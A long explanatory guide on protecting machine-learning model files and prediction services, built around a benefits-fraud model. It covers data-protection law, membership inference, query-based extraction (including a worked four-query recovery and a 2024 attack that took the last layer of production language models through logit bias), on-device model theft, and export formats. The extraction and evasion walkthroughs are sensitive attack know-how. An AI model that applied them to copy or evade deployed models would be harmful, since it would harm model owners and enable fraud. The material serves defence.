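A is the share of people the attacker tests who were in the training data. TPR is the share of those people that the attack correctly identifies, and FPR is the share of everyone else that it wrongly identifies. P is the share of the people identified who were in the data. Suppose the attack identifies 80% of the people in the data and wrongly identifies 20% of the rest. If one person in 100 was in the data, P is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.198), or about 4%, so about 24 of every 25 identifications would be wrong.

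This model reveals very little on the first view, but on the second it could still do harm. If the data came from a cancer study, an employer who trusted the attack's results might turn down 24 applicants who weren't in the study as well as the one who was. The organisation that supplied the data could lose the public's trust either way.

The second view is right that false identifications hurt people, but nobody could apply it strictly, because there is no limit to the wrong conclusions someone might draw from a model. Measured success is a better basis for testing, provided staff look at the most exposed individuals as well as the average. How much risk is acceptable still depends on what the records are about.

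Some cases don't fit either view well. If every training record in a leaf was fraudulent, the tree reveals this about the whole group, however large it is. Statisticians call this class disclosure and judge it by context, but a tree may have hundreds of such leaves, and Ritchie and colleagues consider it an open question whether any one of them matters. They raise a similar question about images, because a reconstructed face may differ from the original in every pixel and still be recognisable to a friend.

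### When a model counts as personal data

In the EU and the UK, data protection law applies to a model file if it contains personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. In *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021) suggest three categories of model. The first holds only anonymous data, so the law doesn't apply. The second may hold pseudonymised data (records with names replaced by codes), so its owner needs suitable security measures. The third carries enough risk that a contract should also settle who is responsible for the data once the model changes hands.

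The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators should decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of someone extracting training data about individuals from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries. Both assessments take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. A regulator can therefore consider who has access to the file, and may expect stronger evidence of anonymity for a public model than for one that only a few employees can open.

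In its guidance on AI and data protection, the UK Information Commissioner's Office singles out support vector machines and nearest-neighbour models. If these models were trained on personal data, they contain some of it by design, so anyone who receives one has some of those records without an attack. The guidance also discusses membership inference and model inversion, but Smith and colleagues note that the office offers general advice on these risks rather than practical tools for measuring them.

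Under these rules, the benefits office could make a good case that its scikit-learn file is anonymous, since four numbers fitted to thousands of claims reveal almost nothing about any one claimant. It couldn't make that case for an R file that contains the claims, even though both files make identical predictions. If the R file leaked, the office would have to treat the leak as a personal data breach and report it to the regulator within 72 hours of finding out, unless the leak was unlikely to put the claimants at risk.

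## Keeping the model on a server and returning only predictions

The benefits office can stop people from copying its model file by keeping the file on a server and returning only the model's answers. But the answers depend on the parameters, so someone who sees enough answers can work out the parameters, and four answers are enough for the benefits model.

### How the arrangement works

The office puts the file in a folder that only a service account can read. This account belongs to the server's program instead of a person, and the program loads the model when it starts. When a caseworker opens a claim, the claims application sends the server three numbers, and the server sends back a decision, a probability or both. The caseworker never receives the file, and the analyst can no longer copy it from the shared folder.

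Fewer machines load the pickle when the model stays on a server. If an attacker adds malicious code to the file, that code runs on the server but not on the analysts' laptops. The server still has to load the file, so the office still needs a data-only format or another protection against malicious pickles.

The argument that this prevents white-box attacks goes as follows:

1. White-box attacks need the model's parameters.
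2. The parameters are only in the file.
3. The file never leaves the server.
4. Therefore nobody outside the server can carry out a white-box attack.

Stolen passwords and badly configured storage can expose the model file, and an app that runs its model on a phone has to include the file. Even if the file is perfectly safe, every probability the server returns reveals something about the model's parameters, because the server uses them to calculate it.

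### Recovering the example model with four queries

Suppose an attacker can enter any claim and see the probability. They convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which reverses the last step of the model's formula and gives z. The table lists each claim's new-account value, number of past claims, and years at the address, in that order.

| Claim entered | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
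|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.119 | −2.00 | Intercept = −2.00 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.378 | −0.50 | New account = −0.50 + 2.00 = 1.50 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.231 | −1.20 | Past claims = −1.20 + 2.00 = 0.80 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.083 | −2.40 | Years at address = −2.40 + 2.00 = −0.40 |

The attacker now has the whole model and can use the coefficients as if they had come from the file. They don't need to invent claims, because any four real ones that give independent equations will do. A caseworker could therefore collect the scores during a normal morning's work.

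Rounding the answers to two decimal places doesn't help much. The server would return 0.12, 0.38, 0.23 and 0.08, from which the attacker would calculate an intercept of −1.99 and coefficients of about 1.50, 0.78 and −0.45. If the attacker used this copy to recalculate the earlier table of how many past claims can pass, eight of the ten entries would be right. The other two would each be one too high, because the real model gives a claim with that many past claims a z of exactly 0 and flags it.

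The attacker can correct the errors with two more queries. Rounding shifts the log-odds most when the probability is near 0 or 1. The shift can be about 0.07 at a probability of 0.08, but only 0.02 at 0.5. The attacker therefore uses the rough copy to choose claims that should score closer to 0.5. The model returns 0.50 for an older account with five past claims and five years at the address, and also for one with ten claims and fifteen years. Solving the two equations gives 0.80 for past claims and −0.40 for years.

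### Why decisions alone cost the attacker more

If the server returns only "check" or "pass", the attacker has to search for the decision boundary. They could enter a new account with no years at the address and vary the number of past claims, halving the range each time, to find that the answer changes at 0.625. If the server accepts fractions, finding this point to three decimal places in a range from 0 to 10 takes 14 queries.

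With two more searches, the attacker finds that the answer changes at 2.5 claims for an older account with no years at the address, and at 1.125 for a new account with one year. From these three points, they can calculate that the coefficients are 0.75, 0.4 and −0.2 times the size of the intercept. The attack takes about 42 queries instead of four.

An attacker who sees only decisions also can't recover the parameters' actual size, because doubling all four would change the probabilities but leave every decision the same. This doesn't matter to a dishonest claimant, who only wants to know which claims pass. If the server accepts only whole numbers, the attacker can't test values such as 0.625 past claims and so can't locate the boundary as precisely. That extra precision wouldn't help a claimant, who can only submit a whole number of past claims.

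Larger models take more queries to copy because they have more unknown parameters. Each probability returned by a logistic regression gives the attacker one equation, so a model with 100 parameters takes about 100 queries. The equations for a neural network have no simple solution, so the attacker has to train a copy until its predictions match the original's, and the copy may be close but not identical.

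### Attacks on commercial services in 2016 and 2024

In 2016, several companies let customers train models online, and some let those customers charge others for predictions. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that a buyer could copy such a model and stop paying. They trained models on public or artificial data and counted the queries needed to copy them.

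| Model and answers | Average queries | Match with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression, probabilities | 41 | 100% |
| Two-class logistic regression, decisions only | 827 | Over 99% |
| Small neural network, probabilities | 5,410 | Over 99.9% |
| Small neural network, decisions only | 108,200 | About 99% |

Extracting the largest logistic regression took 113 queries when the server returned probabilities. When it returned only decisions, a boundary search like the one above took 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as the attack with probabilities. The 827 in the table comes from a different method. It trains a copy, queries the model on the inputs where the copy is least certain, and repeats.

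The researchers then attacked models they had set up in their own accounts on two live services. They copied a handwritten-digit recognition model on Amazon's service with 650 queries, in 70 seconds, for seven cents. Copying a credit-risk decision tree on BigML took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. Because a tree has no equation to solve, the attack changed one input at a time and used the confidence values, which often differ between leaves, to detect when it reached a new leaf.

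Copying a model can also make it easier to reconstruct the training data. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a model that identified 40 people from photographs. An existing black-box attack would have needed about 800,000 queries to reconstruct all 40 faces. The researchers instead copied the model with 41,216 queries, ran a white-box attack on the copy, and got faces that looked the same as those from an attack on the original.

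They also copied a kernel logistic regression model, which stores some of its training records, and recovered images that revealed individual training examples. A research environment might plan to put an instance-based model on a server because the model's file contains patients' records. This would hide the file, but detailed answers from the server may still reveal some of the records.

Large language models have far too many parameters to copy this way, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of some of OpenAI's models (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, the list has 4,096 numbers and the layer produces 32,000 scores.

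The scores can therefore vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Once an attacker has about that many complete lists of scores, every new list is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can work out the length of the internal list, known as the model's width, from the number of score lists needed to reach this point. A standard calculation on the same score lists then recovers the layer, apart from a transformation that can't be determined from the scores.

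OpenAI's service returned the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. The researchers used this setting to push different tokens into the top five until they had scores for every token.

With OpenAI's permission, "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" extracted the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. It also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed the widths. The paper estimated that extracting the last layers of those two versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't extract them. It reported no obvious way to extract anything beyond the last layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer.

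### Query attacks in 2025 and 2026

Those prices are out of date, because OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, and OpenAI has retired ada and babbage. But the algebra for logistic regression still works, so a service that returns probabilities from such a model is as exposed today as one was in 2016, unless it limits the queries it accepts.

Hiding the probabilities still slows attacks but does not stop them, as the query counts in *Random Logit Scaling* showed. Those counts are for evasion rather than for recovering exact parameters, but an approximate copy can be enough for evasion.

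Similarly, someone who wants a cheap rival to a large language model can train their own model on its answers, which is called distillation, without learning any of the original's parameters. Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing exact parameters would be any worse for developers than distillation.

### Giving less detailed answers

The National Cyber Security Centre advises owners to return only the prediction unless a user or another process needs more, and warns that some attacks work from the prediction alone. If the benefits office removes the probability, and the model flags 50 claims on a day when caseworkers have time to check 20, they can no longer pick the 20 most suspicious.

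Rounding confidence values inconveniences honest users less, but its effectiveness depends on the model. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack against logistic regressions with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack that used only the model's decisions. On most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four places made the attack much less effective because more leaves then had the same confidence value.

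The office could instead show "low", "medium" or "high", but an attacker who knows the cut-offs can work out the actual size of the coefficients as well as their ratios. Suppose "medium" runs from 0.5 to 0.8, which means z runs from 0 to 1.39. An attacker who finds both ends of the band knows that z changed by 1.39 between them, and can use this to calculate the size of the coefficients.

The server can also return different amounts of detail to different people. Claimants could learn only whether the office is checking their claim, caseworkers could see a band, and the two or three engineers who maintain the model could see the full probability. The National Cyber Security Centre recommends a similar arrangement, with summaries or charts for people who need some insight but whom the owner doesn't fully trust. However, caseworkers would be slower to notice a fault. If every score suddenly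 rose by 0.2, they might take a week to notice from the bands, when they might have spotted it that morning from the numbers.

Commercial services face the same trade-off. Removing logit bias would have stopped the 2024 attack, but developers use it to keep a model's answers in a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of its uses. They also suggested not allowing logit bias and probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding random noise to the scores could also prevent the attack, but might make the model less useful.

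### Limiting and recording queries

Limiting queries does not protect the benefits model if the server returns probabilities, because any workable limit would allow the four queries an attacker needs. Limits help more with larger models and with servers that return only decisions. At 100 queries a day, the 2,050-query attack would take three weeks, and copying a small neural network from its decisions would take about three years.

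A daily query limit has to be high enough for the busiest honest user. An office that processes 500 claims a day couldn't work with a limit of 100. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts. To catch that, the owner has to compare queries across accounts, which means storing a large number of them.

Logging has a similar weakness. The National Cyber Security Centre recommends deciding in advance what normal use looks like, flagging anything unusual for review and, where necessary, slowing the responsible user's queries. This can catch a boundary search, which involves many nearly identical queries in a short time, but not a caseworker who writes down the scores of four genuine claims. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers can often get past systems designed to detect malicious queries.

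Logs are still useful after a leak, because they show who had received enough predictions to build a copy. But the benefits office's log would record claimants' circumstances, so the office would have to protect it like the claims database.

The office's claims application could also send the server a claim's reference number instead of the three inputs, and the server could look up the inputs. Nobody could then test made-up claims, so a boundary search would be very slow. But staff could no longer check how a score would change if a record turned out to be wrong. This restriction is only useful if the server also hides the probabilities, because an attacker could still work out the model from four real claims and their probabilities.

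The people best placed to copy the benefits model are those with a login, such as caseworkers. An ordinary claimant is in a much weaker position, because they see only one decision per claim and each experiment is a real claim that the office might investigate. Keeping the model on a server therefore comes close to preventing claimants from copying it. It also comes close to preventing anyone from copying a large neural network, since no attack described here recovered one in full.

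### Models on phones and other devices

An app that has to work without an internet connection needs its model on the phone. Running the model there also keeps users' photos and messages off the company's servers. But the company has to give the model file to every user, including those who want to copy it.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. It checked whether the bytes of each model file looked random, as encrypted data does. In 602 of the apps (41%), the models had no encryption, so anyone could copy them by unpacking the app.

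Encryption made theft harder but often didn't prevent it. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, which leaves a readable copy in the phone's memory. The researchers selected 82 apps that appeared to have encrypted models, ran them on their own phones and searched the memory. They could start the model in only 29, partly because many of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted models from 18 of the 29, or 62%, although the paper gives 66%.

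Many developers buy models from the same few suppliers, so 347 apps used the models that the researchers extracted. One loan app encrypted each model separately, packed them together and then encrypted the package. This didn't protect the models, because the app had to decrypt and unpack them before it could use them. Sun and colleagues chose a simple method to show what a moderately skilled attacker could do.

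*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Methods that read a phone's memory, or infer a model from side effects such as timing, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps, so the results from 2020 may be hard to repeat on a large scale. But the review also reports that a tool called DeMistify reused the models of 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, despite encryption and other protections.

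Some developers instead disguise the model by removing descriptive names from the file or compiling the model into machine code. This hides the structure from a casual reader, but tools exist to reverse the disguise, including *NeuroDeX* (2025), which decompiles neural networks. An attacker may not need to reverse it, because they can run the disguised model and use its answers.

Models that come with a phone's operating system can be just as easy to read. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports readable parameters in 368 of 1,137 model files collected from Apple devices and published system software. The evidence for some of these is weak, since 43 of the 281 blocks of parameters counted passed the paper's test only because every number in the sample was the same. Some of the models also aren't worth hiding, such as those that only help the phone manage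 battery charging.

A text-message filter is different, because spammers want to get past it. Using their own copy of Apple's filter for Indian English, the researchers added invisible characters to 20 messages and changed the filter's answer for 13 of them. A spammer with a copy could run the same test without sending any messages.

On a simulated iPhone with Apple's restrictions removed, they also changed a model's answer for seven of eight test inputs by editing 16 bytes of a file. An attacker would need the same level of control over a real phone, because Apple normally seals the part of the disk that stores these models.

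Secure hardware addresses the main weakness of encryption. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a device's processor and memory that ordinary programs can't read, even if the attacker controls the operating system. The app can decrypt and run its model there. The difficulty in 2020 was speed, because the protected area of a phone had limited computing power and couldn't easily reach the graphics processor, which 54% of the apps with models used.

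*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences on phones, reports that developers can now put the whole model in protected hardware or only selected layers or weights. Protecting a few layers is quicker but leaves the others exposed. The survey also covers authorisation, which restricts who can use a model, and watermarking, which helps an owner show that a rival's model is a copy. It concludes that the existing defences are partial and have drawbacks in security, speed and ease of use. It adds that many of the attacks depend on conditions that a real attacker might not find.

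Even perfect hardware wouldn't stop an attacker from extracting the model through queries. The phone's owner can query it as often as they like, and the company's server has no record of it. Agyemang and colleagues measured between 13 and 52 milliseconds per prediction for Apple's text-message classifiers. At 52 milliseconds each, an attacker could make 108,200 queries in about an hour and a half, compared with three years under the daily limit.

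An app developer can keep the most sensitive checks on a server and leave the rest on the phone. This requires a reliable connection and sends users' data to the company. In 2020, developers mostly did the opposite. Sun and colleagues found 872 apps that used models on the phone to check whether the camera was looking at a real person, but they found no security checks among the server models they could identify.

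## Shipping only coefficients or rules

The benefits office can make predictions without a model object, using only four numbers, a cut-off and one line of arithmetic. If it copies these out of the model, the program that makes the decisions never has to load a pickle, but anyone who can read the numbers still has the whole model.

### Writing out the example model

The numbers fit in a small JSON file:

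```
{
  "intercept": -2.0,
  "coefficients": {
    "new_account": 1.5,
    "claims_past_year": 0.8,
    "years_at_address": -0.4
  },
  "check_if_probability_at_least": 0.5
}
```

The office's program reads the file and does the multiplication and addition itself. As with safetensors, an attacker who replaces the file can change the decisions but can't normally run code.

The office could also put the model in its claims database as one expression in SQL, the language that most databases use for queries:

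```
CASE WHEN -2.0 + 1.5 * new_account
               + 0.8 * claims_past_year
               - 0.4 * years_at_address >= 0
     THEN 'check' ELSE 'pass' END
```

The expression compares z with 0, so it doesn't have to calculate a probability. With a cut-off of 0.37, the office would compare z with ln(0.37 / 0.63), which is about −0.53.

A short decision tree becomes a list of conditions. The tree from the section on evasion needs only one rule:

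```
IF new_account = 1
   AND claims_past_year > 1.5
   AND years_at_address <= 2.5
THEN check
OTHERWISE pass
```

Rounding the fractions in the rules can change a decision. Changing "more than 1.5 claims" to "at least 2 claims" is harmless, because claims are counted in whole numbers. But if the office records part-years, changing "at most 2.5 years" to "at most 2 years" would alter the decision for someone who has lived at their address for two years and three months.

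### PMML and code generators

Copying four numbers by hand is easy, but mistakes become likely with 40. PMML (Predictive Model Markup Language) is a standard format that many statistical programs can write and read. It uses XML, a text format that labels each item with a tag. The main part of the benefits model looks like this:

```
<RegressionTable targetCategory="1" intercept="-2.0">
  <NumericPredictor name="new_account" coefficient="1.5"/>
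  <NumericPredictor name="claims_past_year" coefficient="0.8"/>
  <NumericPredictor name="years_at_address" coefficient="-0.4"/>
</RegressionTable>
```

A PMML file can also describe how to prepare the inputs, but it may contain more than is needed to make predictions. A tree in PMML can include the number of training records at each branch, a support vector machine includes its support vectors, and a nearest-neighbour model includes its training records. Converting one of these models from pickle to PMML removes the executable instructions but keeps the personal data.

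Other tools turn a trained model into source code. The free tool m2cgen, for example, can translate a scikit-learn model into C, Java, JavaScript and several other languages, and the resulting program runs without a machine-learning library. But an attacker who can replace that program can run code on the server, just as with a pickle. The same is true of the SQL expression if the server reads it from an uploaded file and runs it unchecked. The office should treat generated code and SQL as part of the server's software, and let analysts upload only numbers.

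Scikit-learn's export_text function prints a tree as readable rules, but by default it rounds split points to two decimal places and truncates very deep trees. A live system that uses this output may therefore run a slightly different model.

### Reproducing the preparation of the inputs

The exported numbers only work if the new program prepares its inputs exactly as the training program did. Some of this preparation can go into the coefficients. Suppose the training program rescaled years at the address by subtracting the average, 6, and dividing by the standard deviation, 5, and the model's coefficient for the rescaled value was −2.0. The contribution to z is then:

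−2.0 × (years − 6) / 5 = 2.4 − 0.4 × years

The office can export a coefficient of −0.4 and add 2.4 to the intercept. The new program can then use unscaled years, and the average and standard deviation of the training data no longer appear in the file.

Other steps need rewriting, and two programming languages may treat the same data differently. If the office converts days to years by dividing by 365, 900 days becomes 2.47 years in Python but 2 in many databases, which drop the fraction when dividing whole numbers. Dropping the fraction adds 0.19 to z.

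Missing values can cause more harm. Scikit-learn's logistic regression stops with an error if an input is missing. In SQL, arithmetic on a missing value gives a missing result, so the comparison with 0 doesn't succeed. The expression above then returns "pass", so a claimant could avoid checks by leaving a date blank. The office can prevent this by adding a condition at the start that sends incomplete claims to a caseworker.

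### Testing that both versions agree

Before switching over, the office should run the same inputs through both versions and compare the outputs. The best time to do this is at the end of training, when the original model is still in memory and nobody has to load a pickle to run it.

The benefits model is small enough to test on every plausible claim. Two kinds of account, 0 to 20 past claims and 0 to 60 whole years at the address give 2,562 combinations. The decisions should match exactly, but the scores may differ by a tiny amount, such as a billionth, because programs round their arithmetic differently.

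Claims on the boundary are the most likely to reveal a mistake. An older account with five past claims and five years at the address has a z of exactly 0, so the office's rule flags it. A programmer who typed > instead of >= would let it pass.

An older account with three claims and one year should also score 0, but ordinary Python arithmetic gives about 0.0000000000000003, because computers can't store 0.8 or 0.4 exactly in binary. If another program's rounding produced a tiny negative number, the claim would pass. The office can avoid this by multiplying everything by ten and testing whether −20 + 15 × (new account) + 8 × (past claims) − 4 × (years) is at least 0. Computers handle whole numbers of this size exactly.

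For a tree, the test should include values just below, exactly at and just above each split point. Scikit-learn's trees round their inputs to about seven significant digits before comparing them, so a value extremely close to a split point can take different branches in the original and the copy. If a model has too many possible inputs to test them all, the test should use a mixture of real and invented cases. If the office publishes the test, it should publish only the invented cases.

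### Where the expression is kept

The exported model has no instructions for rebuilding an object, no training records and none of the pickle's incidental details, such as settings and library version. But it gives the same answer as the original for every claim, so a fraudster can still use it to draw up the same table of claims that pass. How much this matters depends on where the office puts the exported model.

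| Place | Who can read the expression | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Server code | Staff with access to the code or the server | Staff who can change the server's software |
| Browser page | Every visitor | Each visitor, in their own copy |
| Public repository | Everyone, including past versions | People who can approve changes |

If the expression is in server code, claimants see only the decisions. If the office stores it in the database, it should check who can view the database's saved queries, because those people may include analysts who have no access to the server code.

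A browser page suits a rule that people are meant to know, such as the formula for estimating someone's entitlement. The visitor's details needn't leave their computer. But the browser has to download the rule, so visitors can read it, and shortening the variable names only slows them down. They can also edit the page to make it return "pass", so the office must repeat the calculation on its own server before acting on the result.

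Publishing the expression in a repository lets outsiders check it for mistakes or unfairness without letting them alter the office's version. Publishing it this way is also the hardest choice to reverse, because deleted coefficients remain in the repository's history and other people may already have copies. If the office later makes a private repository public, its history would also reveal old coefficients.

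### Why statisticians consider regression coefficients safe

Publishing the coefficients may help fraudsters, but it rarely exposes anyone in the training data. Staff at trusted research environments usually release regression coefficients with little scrutiny.

Simpler statistics can leak much more easily. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) gives the example of a village where 16 people earn £49,125 on average. A researcher publishes that average and also the average without the highest earner, which is £32,400. The two totals are £786,000 and £486,000, so the highest earner makes £300,000.

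An intruder can't subtract one regression from another so easily, because the calculation mixes everyone's values and adding one person changes all the coefficients. Ritchie (2011), in *Disclosure control for regression outputs*, works through the algebra for linear regression. Each coefficient gives the intruder one equation, so the intruder can't solve for more unknown values than there are coefficients. If a linear regression has four coefficients and its training data has four values for each of 10,000 people, the intruder would need to know 39,996 of the 40,000 values to work out the last four.

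Statisticians therefore class the coefficients as "safe statistics", and Ritchie and colleagues include those from logistic regression. "Safe" here means safe for the people in the data, not for the model's owner. Ritchie also describes this safety as relative in *Operationalising ‘safe statistics’*. Exceptions exist, but he considers them too unlikely in genuine research to justify checking every result.

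### The one-person exception

Suppose a researcher uses linear regression to predict pay from a single yes-or-no variable. Four people in the first group earn 30,000 on average, and the only person in the second group earns 91,000. Such a regression reproduces each group's average, so the intercept is 30,000 and the coefficient is 61,000. Adding them gives the exact pay of the person in the second group.

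Ritchie's SACRO guide recommends two checks. The first is on the residual degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of records minus the number of coefficients. Many facilities require at least 10, and this regression has 3. If the first group had 4,000 people, the regression would pass with 3,999, but the second group's only member would be just as exposed. So the guide also tells staff to reject any regression on a single yes-or-no variable and ask for a table instead, which shows how many people are in each group.

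The same problem can occur with more variables if the model includes every combination of them. In one of the guide's examples, a wage regression uses sex, ethnicity and the combination of the two, and its coefficients reproduce a table of four average wages. When this example appeared in an exam for people training to check outputs, the vast majority didn't notice the problem. According to *Quantitative Data*, an online guide to the subject, staff can release coefficients "with no further checks". That is reasonable for most regressions, but staff who followed this advice would release this one too.

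A linear regression fits perfectly for anyone who is alone in a category, even when the model has other inputs. An intruder who knew all that person's other details could calculate the outcome. Ritchie thinks it is reasonable to ignore this risk, because the intruder would also have to know that nobody else was in the category.

The benefits model could have a similar weakness. If only one of the old claims came from a new account, scikit-learn's default settings would make the new-account coefficient equal to y − p, where y is 1 if that claim was fraudulent and 0 if not, and p is the model's probability for it. A positive coefficient would mean the claim was fraudulent. The example's coefficient of 1.5 is too big to have come from one claim, because y − p is never more than 1.

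*Disclosure detection in research environments in practice* (Ritchie, 2007) lists other exceptions. If a model fits almost perfectly, anyone who knows a person's inputs can closely predict that person's outcome, though work by Statistics New Zealand suggests that the model would have to explain about 99% of the variation. The UK's Office for National Statistics also banned regressions on repeated data from a single person or company, because all the coefficients would describe that one subject.

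Statistics published alongside the coefficients can be riskier than the coefficients themselves. Many programs save a covariance matrix to calculate margins of error. For a simple unweighted regression, someone who also knows the variance of the model's errors can use this matrix to recover counts and totals from the training data. The benefits office doesn't need the matrix for predictions, so it can leave the matrix out.

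### Whether to withhold a coefficient

In a paper he circulated in 2006 and reissued in 2011, Ritchie originally recommended that researchers take the extra precaution of withholding at least one coefficient that outsiders couldn't work out from other published information. In the pay example, publishing only the 61,000 would show the gap between the two groups but not what anyone earned. The Office for National Statistics had used this rule since early 2004 and received few complaints because researchers often leave the less interesting coefficients out of their papers anyway.

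Ritchie (2019), in *Analyzing the disclosure risk of regression coefficients*, concluded that linear regression coefficients pose no substantive risk in realistic conditions. He attributed earlier writers' disagreement partly to institutions' perceptions of risk and partly to confusion between bad statistics and disclosive ones. The SACRO guide, which relies on his paper, no longer treats withholding a coefficient as necessary.

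Withholding a coefficient wouldn't suit the benefits office in any case, because, as Ritchie acknowledged in the original proposal, it isn't an option when people need the model for prediction. Without the intercept, the office could still rank claims from most to least suspicious, but it couldn't tell which ones reached the cut-off. It would do better to count the training records in each category before exporting the model, and to merge or drop any category with only a few.

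### Models that are too big to write out

A random forest of 500 trees with 1,000 leaves each has 499,500 split points. A code generator can write them all out as code, but nobody could check that code by reading it, and some programming tools can't handle code that long. XGBoost can save its ensembles as JSON, which avoids both pickle and generated code, though the file is no easier to review. Neural networks have even more parameters, so safetensors or ONNX is a better choice for them.

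The statisticians' assurances don't cover these models either. Ritchie and colleagues note that a very large statistical model might have about a hundred coefficients, while a machine-learning model may have millions of parameters. Having more parameters raises the chance that some of them reveal something about one person.

A nearest-neighbour model has no coefficients to export, so writing it out would mean copying the training records.

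### Choosing a simpler model

If the office's best model were a large ensemble, the office could use a logistic regression or a short tree instead and accept some loss of accuracy. On tabular data, the loss may be small. In the card-fraud study by Fok and colleagues, the random forest's recall was three to eight percentage points higher than the logistic regression's, depending on which of the paper's figures is right.

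*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 282 comparisons of the two methods from 71 medical studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning and logistic regression did equally well on average, with a margin of error equivalent to an AUC of 0.80 rising or falling by about 0.03. In the other 137, machine learning did better, equivalent to a rise in AUC from 0.80 to 0.85, but flawed testing may account for some of that.

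On images, simple models do much worse. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) tested several methods on handwritten digits. A linear classifier misread 12% of them, while a neural network called LeNet-5 misread less than 1%. An organisation that needs to read handwriting therefore can't switch to logistic regression for security without losing too much accuracy.

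The office can measure its own loss by training both models on the same old claims and testing them on claims neither has seen. If the ensemble would catch 15 more frauds a year, worth £2,000 each, the office could compare that £30,000 with the cost of testing the ensemble for privacy leaks and protecting its file. It should also count the claims each model wrongly flags, because a model can catch more fraud just by flagging more claims.

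A simpler model also makes tampering easier to spot. A reviewer would immediately see that the new-account coefficient had changed from 1.5 to 0, but would find it very hard to notice a few altered split points among 499,500.

Simplicity doesn't help keep the model secret, though, since a smaller model takes fewer queries to copy. The simpler model is a good choice if the office mainly wants to protect claimants' records and the server, but a poor one if it mainly worries that fraudsters might learn how it picks claims to check.

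## Controlling who can read and replace model files

The benefits office's server has to read the model file, and somebody has to replace the file when the office retrains the model. Nobody else needs access, but many more people usually have it, because each step between training a model and using it can leave a copy with its own permissions.

### Where copies collect

Suppose an analyst trains the model on a laptop, in a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results), and adds the saved file to the team's code repository. An automatic process then packs the file into a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The process also uploads the file to a bucket, a named storage area in the cloud, and enters it in a model registry, a catalogue of the office's models and their versions. A backup system copies most of this overnight.

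| Place | Who can usually read the model | Who can usually replace it | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | The analyst, IT administrators and any program the analyst runs | The same people and programs | Encrypt the disk and delete the file after uploading it |
| Notebook | Anyone who receives the notebook, if it displays the parameters | Anyone who can edit the notebook | Clear the results before saving |
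| Code repository | Everyone with access to the project | Everyone who can change the project's files | Keep model files out |
| Container image | Everyone who can download the image | Everyone who can publish images | Leave the model out, or restrict downloads |
| Storage bucket | Often the whole team | Often the whole team | Separate reading from writing |
| Model registry | Most of the data scientists | Most of the data scientists | Make a second person approve each new version |
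| Backup | Backup administrators, and sometimes a supplier | The same people | Encrypt the backups and set an expiry date |

Notebooks are easy to overlook because they don't look like model files. Analysis Function's *Open sourcing analytical code* (2023), which the Office for National Statistics wrote for government analysts, warns that notebooks store outputs as well as code. If the analyst displays the coefficients to check them, the notebook contains the whole benefits model as readable text. Displaying the first five rows of the training table adds five people's claims. The guidance also tells users of RStudio, a program for working in R, to turn off automatic saving of data and history.

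Code repositories normally use Git, which keeps every version of every file. If the analyst adds the model in January and deletes it in June, anyone with a full copy of the repository can still open the January version. The office can prevent this with an ignore rule, which is a list of files that Git should leave out:

```
models/
*.pkl
*.joblib
*.pt
```

The first line excludes a whole folder, which is useful if the office exports its coefficients as JSON, because excluding every JSON file would also leave out settings that the program needs. Git applies ignore rules only to files it isn't already tracking, and an analyst can override them. A check on the repository's server that rejects model files is more reliable, because it works regardless of how each analyst has set up their laptop.

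Removing a model from a repository's history is harder than keeping it out, because the office has to rewrite the history and then persuade everyone with a copy to replace it. The Analysis Function guidance says that before a team opens a private repository to the public, the entire version history must be safe to share. A team that isn't sure its history is safe can keep that repository private and publish finished versions in a separate one, but the public then can't see how the code developed.

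Container images have a similar problem because they consist of layers, each of which records changes to the one below. Deleting the model in a later layer hides it from the running program, but anyone who downloads the image can extract it from the earlier layer. The office could leave the model out of the image and have the server fetch it from the bucket when it starts. Fewer people could then read the model, but it would be easier to replace, because someone could overwrite the file in the bucket without publishing a new image.

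A model registry often stores only a pointer to a file in a bucket, so strict registry permissions do little to protect the file if the whole team can access the bucket. The server should also request a specific version from the registry, because if it requests the latest, anyone who can register a model can decide what the server loads.

### Separate permissions for reading and writing

The office can give its training program and its server different service accounts. The training account can add files to the bucket but can't read or overwrite existing ones. The server's account can read approved models but can't change anything. Staff have no permanent access, but an engineer who needs to examine a model gets permission to read it for a day.

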